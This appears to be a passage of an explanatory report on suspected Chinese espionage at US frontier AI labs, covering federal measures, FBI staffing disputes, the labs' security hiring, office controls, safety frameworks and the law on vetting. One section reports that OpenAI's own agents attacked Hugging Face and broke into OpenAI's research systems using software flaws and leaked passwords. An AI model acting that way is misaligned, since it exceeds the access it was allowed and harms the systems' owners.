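The only attack Trump names in this paragraph is distillation, but the help with vetting would be more useful against insiders. Government files might record a contact with a foreign intelligence officer that no commercial background check would find. Even with that help, a lab would need to limit what each person can copy.

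The scheme is voluntary for labs, and the agencies can choose which kinds of help to offer. The FBI investigates suspected spies inside the United States, but the paragraph gives it no specific role in developing the partnerships. The other agencies could still involve it.

Trump also ordered a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues", due within 90 days. It might cover spies at the labs, or only weapons and intelligence programmes, so its existence isn't evidence for or against the claims.

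In another provision, Trump told the Director of National Intelligence to give priority to collecting and analysing foreign AI technologies, which could help settle whether China has the labs' secrets. If American intelligence obtained a Chinese lab's training code, analysts might recognise an unpublished American method in it, but only if the American lab had shared that method with the government. Analysts would also have to rule out that the Chinese lab had discovered the method independently, and the public might never hear the result.

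### One task force formed, another disbanded

On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). Attorney General Todd Blanche had set it up in a memorandum of 13 October, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The task force includes representatives of the FBI and the department's National Security Division. It will be the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, a federal body chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.

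The task force coordinates investigations run by others. It sorts out overlaps between offices and recommends which threats to prioritize. If it asks, prosecutors should notify it when they open an AI-related investigation and again before they bring charges or settle, though they can skip this in an emergency. These notices could help officials detect repeated compromise, for example if prosecutors in two cities were investigating engineers who had dealt with the same recruiter.

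The memorandum, as quoted in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, is mainly about "misuse" of the technology by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, rather than theft from labs. That describes hackers who use Claude to attack companies better than it describes an employee who copies Claude's weights. But Blanche also refers to protecting America's lead "against compromise", which could cover theft. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the unit must stop foreign states from compromising American AI, which makes it sound more like a spy-catching unit than the quoted passages do.

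The Trump administration has reportedly closed the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, an older body with a more direct role in stopping technology transfers. The Department of Justice's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*, from February 2023, describes a joint effort with the FBI, Homeland Security investigators and 14 US attorneys' offices in 12 metropolitan regions. The strike force was meant to keep hostile states from acquiring sensitive technologies, including AI. By the end of 2024 it had brought charges in 25 criminal cases, according to IANS's summary of The New York Times' December 2026 investigation.

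Six people told the Times that the administration later disbanded the strike force. The 2026 legal analysis on Mondaq still refers to the strike force's "maturity", so the change seems to have been easy to miss.

A White House official answered that the administration had taken "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions" to protect American technology from foreign adversaries. In the passage IANS quotes, the official doesn't deny the disbanding or name any of the actions.

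The strike force's closure probably affects efforts against chip smuggling more than efforts against spying inside the labs, because its announced work centred on export controls. But investigators who trace smuggling networks learn how Chinese buyers obtain American technology, and some of that knowledge may be lost if the teams have dispersed. It isn't clear that the new task force replaces them, since no published description of it includes investigators of its own.

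### The dispute over FBI staffing

NPR's *As Trump focuses the FBI on immigration, counterintelligence is falling behind* (2026) cites five unnamed people familiar with the FBI's work, who said that counterintelligence squads in many of the bureau's 56 field offices have only 50% to 60% of their positions filled. Several offices have cut the number of squads by half.

According to these people, Kash Patel, the FBI's director, did not specifically order the cuts. Field offices moved agents and analysts to violent crime and immigration, which the bureau's leaders had made priorities, and did not replace them.

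In December 2025, The Bulwark's *The FBI Spent a Generation Relearning How to Catch Spies* reported that Patel had reassigned nearly a quarter of all FBI agents to immigration enforcement. The figure came from bureau data that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, had obtained. Former agents said specialists on countries such as China were regularly taking turns on immigration cases.

An FBI spokesperson told NPR, "This is false," and said the bureau had a robust counterintelligence operation and had expanded its counterintelligence task forces to more than 1,500 people. That total includes staff from other agencies and local police, so the FBI's own squads could still have many vacancies. The spokesperson did not give NPR a vacancy rate, which would have answered the claim more directly.

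Patel has told Congress that the FBI has caught more Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean spies under him than under any previous director, a claim that NPR could not verify. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst who also worked for the Senate Intelligence Committee, told NPR she would rather know how many people the government had expelled and how many spy networks it had fully exposed. She said that tracing a network to its source is sometimes more useful than arresting someone.

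The dispute affects how much can be inferred from the lack of a public case against a Chinese agent at a frontier lab. That lack is somewhat stronger evidence that the labs have few spies if the FBI really is catching record numbers of them, and weaker evidence if half the investigator jobs are vacant. The national figures don't settle the matter, because most of the leading labs are in or near San Francisco and nobody has published the vacancy rate for the FBI's office there.

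### What the 2,900 incidents count

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency oversees security at companies that do classified work. It counted roughly 2,900 incidents in fiscal 2025, but these are attempts from any foreign country, so the total doesn't show how many succeeded or how many came from China.

The 7% rise, from more than 2,700 incidents the year before, is also hard to interpret. Reports of suspicious contacts fell over the same period from about 32,000 to just over 22,000, according to IANS. If every incident began as one of these reports, analysts judged about 13% of them to be real attempts, up from about 8% the year before. Companies may have stopped sending in trivial reports, or the analysts may have changed their standards, so the number of incidents could have risen even if foreign spies had tried no harder.

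The count covers cleared companies and universities, not AI labs specifically. A lab with classified contracts might report a suspicious approach to someone working on them, but the agency might never hear about an approach to a researcher elsewhere in the company. The 2,900 incidents are therefore background evidence that foreign spying on American technology is common, but they can't be used to estimate attempts against OpenAI or Anthropic.

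### Feith's counterintelligence map

Some former officials want the government to pay much closer attention to companies outside this system. David Feith, a former State Department official now at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, made this case to the House Intelligence Committee in the second half of 2026. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, he argued that America's most sensitive technology used to be in government laboratories, military sites and a limited set of contractors, but that much of it is now in private companies. He wants American counterintelligence to extend to those companies.

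He proposed that the intelligence agencies look for companies crossing a "counterintelligence threshold", the point at which their technology is important enough for Chinese intelligence to want it. The government would offer these companies a contact to call, intelligence about threats and voluntary security checks. Companies that received classified information or sensitive contracts could face stronger obligations.

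Feith wanted the government to share classified intelligence with frontier labs, help vet their staff and investigate suspicious activity. The labs would have to meet "serious standards" for controlling access, monitoring their systems, securing their suppliers and responding to incidents. Trump's memorandum, NSPM-11, already includes much of the government's side but sets no such standards for the labs. The requirement on suppliers seems particularly sensible after Cathedral got into Anthropic through other companies' software.

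Feith's plan depends on the government having enough skilled people to help. If NPR's sources are right, the FBI would struggle to provide them. Feith acknowledged that Americans are sceptical of the government's competence, but he thought the answer was to build better capacities.

His testimony adds little evidence that spies are already inside the labs. He called the labs "prime targets", which supports the claim that they are being targeted. He also asked the committee to imagine a crisis over Taiwan in which China's army uses a model stolen from a compromised American lab, and said that "pieces" of each scenario had already happened. He cited real incidents that resembled his drone and power grid scenarios, but his examples for the labs were Linwei Ding and distillation, neither of which involved stolen model weights. A confirmed penetration would have helped his case, though he couldn't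 have described a classified one in public testimony.

### Beijing's denials

China's Foreign Ministry called the allegation about Alice Huang "purely unsubstantiated", IANS reports. Chinese officials had been just as dismissive of the distillation accusations. None of these denials is about the claim that Chinese intelligence has agents inside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

A denial would be weak evidence even if it were about the labs, because China would deny having agents there whether or not it had any. It also has no practical way to prove that it has none. Its officials' statements about AI are more useful as evidence of motive. Chen Yixin, the head of the MSS, criticised American restrictions on access to advanced technology in the same September remarks in which he stressed the importance of AI, according to Dorfman and Cadell. Such restrictions give China more reason to steal technology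 it can't buy.

### What official action reveals

The American measures show that officials are worried about theft. Vetting is meant to keep spies out, so offering to vet a lab's staff would be sensible even if nobody had ever spied on it.

The measures are mild, which could suggest that officials don't know of any thorough penetration. A president who knew that China could take the labs' latest models at any time might be expected to demand stricter security and to add counterintelligence agents rather than let their numbers fall. But governments often respond slowly to threats they know about. Former FBI officials told Dorfman and Cadell that the government and technology companies have sometimes played down or suppressed suspected spying cases to protect business interests, as Trump reportedly did over Nvidia. Officials might also avoid visible measures that would alert a spy they were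 watching.

The existence of classified evidence doesn't favour either side, because that evidence could equally be reassuring. For example, American intelligence might have intercepted messages in which Chinese engineers complain that they can't work out how OpenAI trained a model. The government would have good reason to keep those messages secret too, because publishing them would reveal to Beijing which communications the US was reading.

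US intelligence agencies could publish a short judgement on whether a Chinese intelligence service has obtained core secrets from any frontier lab, and state their level of confidence, without revealing their sources. Congress could ask them to do so.

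## How the labs have responded

The labs hold the access logs and personnel files that could settle some of these claims. In the replies that reporters have published, OpenAI and Anthropic neither confirm nor deny that Chinese intelligence has people inside the companies. Anthropic admitted more in a filing to investors. Both companies have hired former intelligence officers, and OpenAI has moved many engineers to security work.

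### Answers to the press

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it treats protecting its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance", according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). NDTV reported that OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann had told Reuters almost the same thing earlier in November, adding that recent measures showed the company's security programme "doing its job". A lab could make these statements whether or not it had a Chinese agent on its staff.

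Labs have legitimate reasons to be vague. No company can prove that it has no spies, and one that denied having any would look foolish if one were later arrested. Embarrassment probably matters too. Antena 3's *Cel mai mare pericol pentru giganții tech nu sunt hackerii* reports that experts told CNN most companies would rather keep quiet than admit to weaknesses.

Google DeepMind gave an equally general answer to Gladstone's allegations in 2024. Meta and xAI have made no well-known statement, which may only reflect reporters' focus on OpenAI and Anthropic.

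Denials about particular incidents are more useful. Anthropic said that Cathedral's agents had not reached its model weights. In a risk report, it also described an access path to some of its models, including Mythos Preview, that had stayed open for several weeks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, nobody had taken weights or breached Anthropic's core networks, and the company closed the path on the day it learned of it. An auditor could check this account against the company's logs. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked protocols for auditing AI companies' security seventh in importance. But the account covers only one path, and Anthropic evidently took weeks to notice it.

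### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made its most informative admission in the prospectus for its November 2026 share offering. Constantin reports that the company wrote that it had been targeted, and expected to be targeted again, "by individuals seeking employment under false identities". It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure people after they join.

Investors who lose money can sue a company over a materially misleading statement in its prospectus. The State of AI, a news site, contrasts what a company discloses in a prospectus with Anthropic's earlier warnings about AI, which did the company little harm and helped its image as the cautious lab.

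But legal liability mostly encourages companies to warn too much. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, pointed out that sprawling lists of risks are common, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A sentence about what a hostile state "could" do is therefore weak evidence. The sentence about false identities is stronger evidence because it reports something that has already happened.

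Both press summaries of Anthropic's filing present pressure on staff as a possibility, which is a slight reason to think that management knew of no serious case. Management might not know of a successful spy, however. Regulators can penalize a company for describing a risk as hypothetical when it knows the event has occurred. In 2024 the technology company Unisys agreed to pay $4 million after the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused it of doing this with computer break-ins.

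The quoted sentence doesn't specify which country was behind the false applicants or whether any of them got a job. North Korea seems most likely, although some applicants may have been ordinary fraudsters. Anthropic (2025) found that North Korean operatives were using Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass coding tests and then do the work at large American technology companies. It did not say that it was one of those employers. US intelligence agencies also attribute the scheme to North Korea in their 2026 threat assessment. The MSS could use false identities as well, but a researcher with a genuine career would pass a background check much more easily.

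Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed training a new frontier model for more than a month while it strengthened its safeguards against theft of weights and other intellectual property, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. A company would hardly take those risks for show, so its managers must have thought the existing safeguards too weak for the new model. The passage NDTV reported doesn't mention a theft that prompted the delay.

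### Watching and warning staff

Anthropic hired 33 people for counter-intelligence jobs in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to figures from the research firm Revelio Labs cited in CzechCrunch's *Nejžádanější profese ve světě umělé inteligence*. OpenAI's number rose from nine to 22. The Financial Times found that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff, and that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. Aristedes Mahairas, OpenAI's head of corporate security since August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI.

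These employees deal with spying by insiders. They can ask why an engineer is reading files from another project, and a former case officer knows how a foreign intelligence service might have first approached that engineer. The hiring figures show a growing effort, but the companies were also growing fast, and the figures don't show what the new staff have found.

The more famous appointees probably matter less. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in August 2025, with members including David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, who ran cybersecurity at the NSA, according to The Straits Times and Constantin. Directors and advisers can tell managers which questions to ask and get the company a hearing in Washington, but they don't search access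 logs.

Google started much earlier. In 2024 Axios contrasted Google, which had invested in counter-espionage for years, with newer AI start-ups, some of which "just haven't thought about it at all", said John Carlin, a former Justice Department official. Google still took more than 19 months to notice Linwei Ding's uploads. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said that such theft is hard to catch unless a company constantly films employees or checks them whenever they leave the building.

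Staff training is meant to stop outsiders from turning honest employees into insider threats. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint describes OpenAI's sessions. Instructors recount how a spy service sent a blond woman with champagne, then a redheaded woman and finally a young man to the hotel room of a US diplomat in Russia. They warn that strangers may offer money or eavesdrop in cafés. They also tell staff not to wear the company's logo outside the office, to use laptop privacy screens on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case cleaners or kitchen staff are working for someone else. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings.

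Training like this is inexpensive, but it depends on people reporting what happens to them, as the Google engineer approached at a gym did. Some companies have discussed the much cruder precaution of no longer sending single men to international conferences, according to Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley*, but spies can blackmail married people too, perhaps more easily.

### Offices and hidden devices

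Constantin reports that OpenAI has closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and that its private and public meeting rooms are in separate areas with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has its own building in Menlo Park, which other staff can't enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These barriers make it harder for a visitor or an employee from another team to overhear a conversation or plant a device, but they don't stop someone who is authorized to be there.

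Abdulrahman Alfozan, who was charged over the recorder at OpenAI, was an engineer at the company. Key4biz reported that investigators found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including recordings of dozens of OpenAI meetings. If so, the company's precautions failed for some time before anyone noticed. Prosecutors said they had no evidence that he was acting for a foreign government, and he denies the charge.

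Anthropic committed in October 2024 to searching its offices for hidden surveillance devices, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. A search addresses a recorder hidden behind a television more directly than a turnstile does. But it finds only devices present at the time, and an employee can also record a meeting on a phone and take the recording home.

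### Code and networks

Reuters reported a much bigger change at OpenAI. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to improving its security infrastructure, according to a single source familiar with the matter. Reuters didn't give the number of engineers. If the report is accurate, OpenAI gave up a good deal of product work to make itself harder to hack.

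OpenAI publicly said it tightened security in August because of the behaviour and abilities of its own models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early signs that the company's forthcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI responded with measures including stricter limits on network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The August changes are therefore poor evidence that OpenAI had found a spy.

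While explaining OpenAI's defences in *The Defender's Window*, the company's president, Greg Brockman, admitted that the agents had penetrated its own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face. They found unknown software flaws and used leaked passwords, as state hackers commonly do. A Chinese intelligence service with similar tools could probably have got through the same defences.

He said that OpenAI was now using its models to check code before release, sort almost all initial security alerts and search for routes an attacker could take. It was also applying "least privilege", giving each person or program only the access it needs. This is the measure most relevant to spies, because it limits what a dishonest engineer, or a hacker with a stolen login, can reach. Former staff had complained for years that people had more access than they needed. Anthropic had announced similar controls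 by March 2025, including several clearance levels and role-based permissions, according to NBC LA's *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices*.

OpenAI has also invited attacks. In November it announced that Cathedral, which had recently broken into Anthropic, would use OpenAI's models to test OpenAI's defences. Paid testers can find weak points that a company's own engineers no longer notice. The labs have less control over their suppliers, and Cathedral got into Anthropic through suppliers' software. A lab can demand better security from a software supplier or switch to another, but it can't easily replace Chinese-made parts in a data centre that someone else owns.

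### What the safety frameworks promise

Labs publish safety frameworks that set out the precautions they will take as their models become more capable. Anthropic's framework used to be unusually explicit about which thieves it did not promise to stop. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, quotes the framework's terms for a level of protection called ASL-3. Anthropic promised to be highly protected against criminal gangs, corporate espionage teams and states that attack many targets indiscriminately, but wrote that it would "consider mitigating risks from sophisticated or state-compromised insiders to be out of scope".

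An employee recruited or coerced by the MSS is a state-compromised insider, so Anthropic had excluded the threat that Coxon and Gladstone describe. When Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to a model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, it said the security measures protected model weights against non-state threats. It still promised controls against less capable insiders, and those controls might catch a careless spy.

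The forum post's title shows that at least one critic doubted whether Anthropic was meeting even this limited commitment. The post argues that "corporate espionage teams" must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. On that reading, the commitment would be demanding for Anthropic because it runs its models in other companies' data centres.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so these sentences describe what it promised before then. OpenAI said in August that it was also rewriting the rules in its framework. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November overview, is organised around containing its models, monitoring them, preventing misuse and responding to incidents, with no separate heading for theft by a foreign state. The zero rating that Google DeepMind gave its own security, which Aschenbrenner reported, dates from 2024.

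A lab that promised to withstand a determined state service would struggle to keep that promise. The reviews reported in December 2026 rated OpenAI and Anthropic below the level at which a lab could probably stop even the standard operations of a leading state service. Gekker and colleagues write that labs face state threats that no company can handle alone. They want governments to share classified intelligence and help pay for protection that a company couldn't justify commercially. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 offers to share classified intelligence with willing labs.

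### The dispute over vetting

Labs began checking staff more closely before the arrests of 2026. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google and OpenAI had tightened their screening of staff and recruits. Sequoia Capital, an investor in xAI, urged some of the companies it backed to do the same, according to Euro2day's *Σκανάρει υπαλλήλους η Silicon Valley, φόβοι για κατασκοπεία από Κίνα*. Some companies use a tool from the intelligence firm Strider that gathers signs of foreign attempts to recruit scientists. According to Márquez's *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Is Reigniting an Old Concern*, if an applicant appears in the tool, the employer can look into the person's family and financial ties.

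Anthropic told the Financial Times that it carries out strict vetting, which seems to conflict with Coxon's complaint that the labs run no background checks. The company may have tightened its checks after he left in September 2026.

There is a strong case for going further. A trusted employee can get past most of the defences that keep hackers out, and Anthropic's filing shows that people lie about who they are to get hired. The US government examines the finances and foreign relatives of people who handle its secrets, and some of the labs' secrets may now be worth as much to China as classified ones. Supporters of nationality limits also don't have to accuse anyone of disloyalty, because Beijing can threaten an engineer's parents if they live in Shanghai but has no such hold over someone whose family lives in Toronto. According to Mint, several Trump administration officials see employing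 Chinese nationals at AI companies as a security weakness and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing.

American law limits what the labs can do on their own. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars employers from rejecting people because of their national origin, and so does California law. Title VII makes an exception for people who fail to meet the requirements of a federal security programme that covers the job. A lab could therefore require deeper checks of everyone who works with model weights, but it would probably need the government to impose such a programme before it could exclude people born in China. Márquez warns that very thorough research into applicants may also break the law.

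A ban on hiring Chinese nationals would hurt the labs, since so many of the top AI specialists in the United States come from China. MacroPolo puts the share at 38%, but that figure is based on papers at a 2022 conference, so it may be out of date, and it doesn't show how many Chinese nationals any one lab employs. Many of those turned away would take their skills to Chinese companies. The China Initiative also showed that investigators can ruin innocent people's careers when they choose suspects by background.

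A list of suspect nationalities would also miss some spies. Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen who worked at Twitter, gave Saudi Arabia information about critics of its government in return for hundreds of thousands of dollars. The MSS could respond to a ban by paying an American who is in debt to spy for it. Allies steal from US companies too; according to Antena 3, French intelligence planted moles at IBM and Texas Instruments between 1987 and 1989 to help a French computer maker.

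Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, two of whom are Chinese agents, and screens everyone with a check that flags 90% of agents and 2% of honest people. The check would flag about 100 honest employees and, most likely, both agents, so a flag would justify a closer look but not a dismissal. If the lab checked only the 100 people with access to its core secrets, it would flag about two honest people, few enough for a security team to talk to at length.

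If the same lab employs 1,000 Chinese nationals, including both agents, removing all of them would mean losing 998 honest employees. Someone who thinks a single leak could end the United States' lead might accept that loss, but someone who thinks the lead depends on those 998 people would not. These figures are invented, and nobody has published the real ones.

Another weakness of checks at hiring is that an employee's circumstances can change later. Aviv Nahum, whose start-up Above Security sells software for detecting insider risks, told the Journal that companies traditionally verify someone's identity and then trust whatever the person does next. Nahum has a commercial interest in this view, but Ding's case supports it, because the trouble there also began after hiring.
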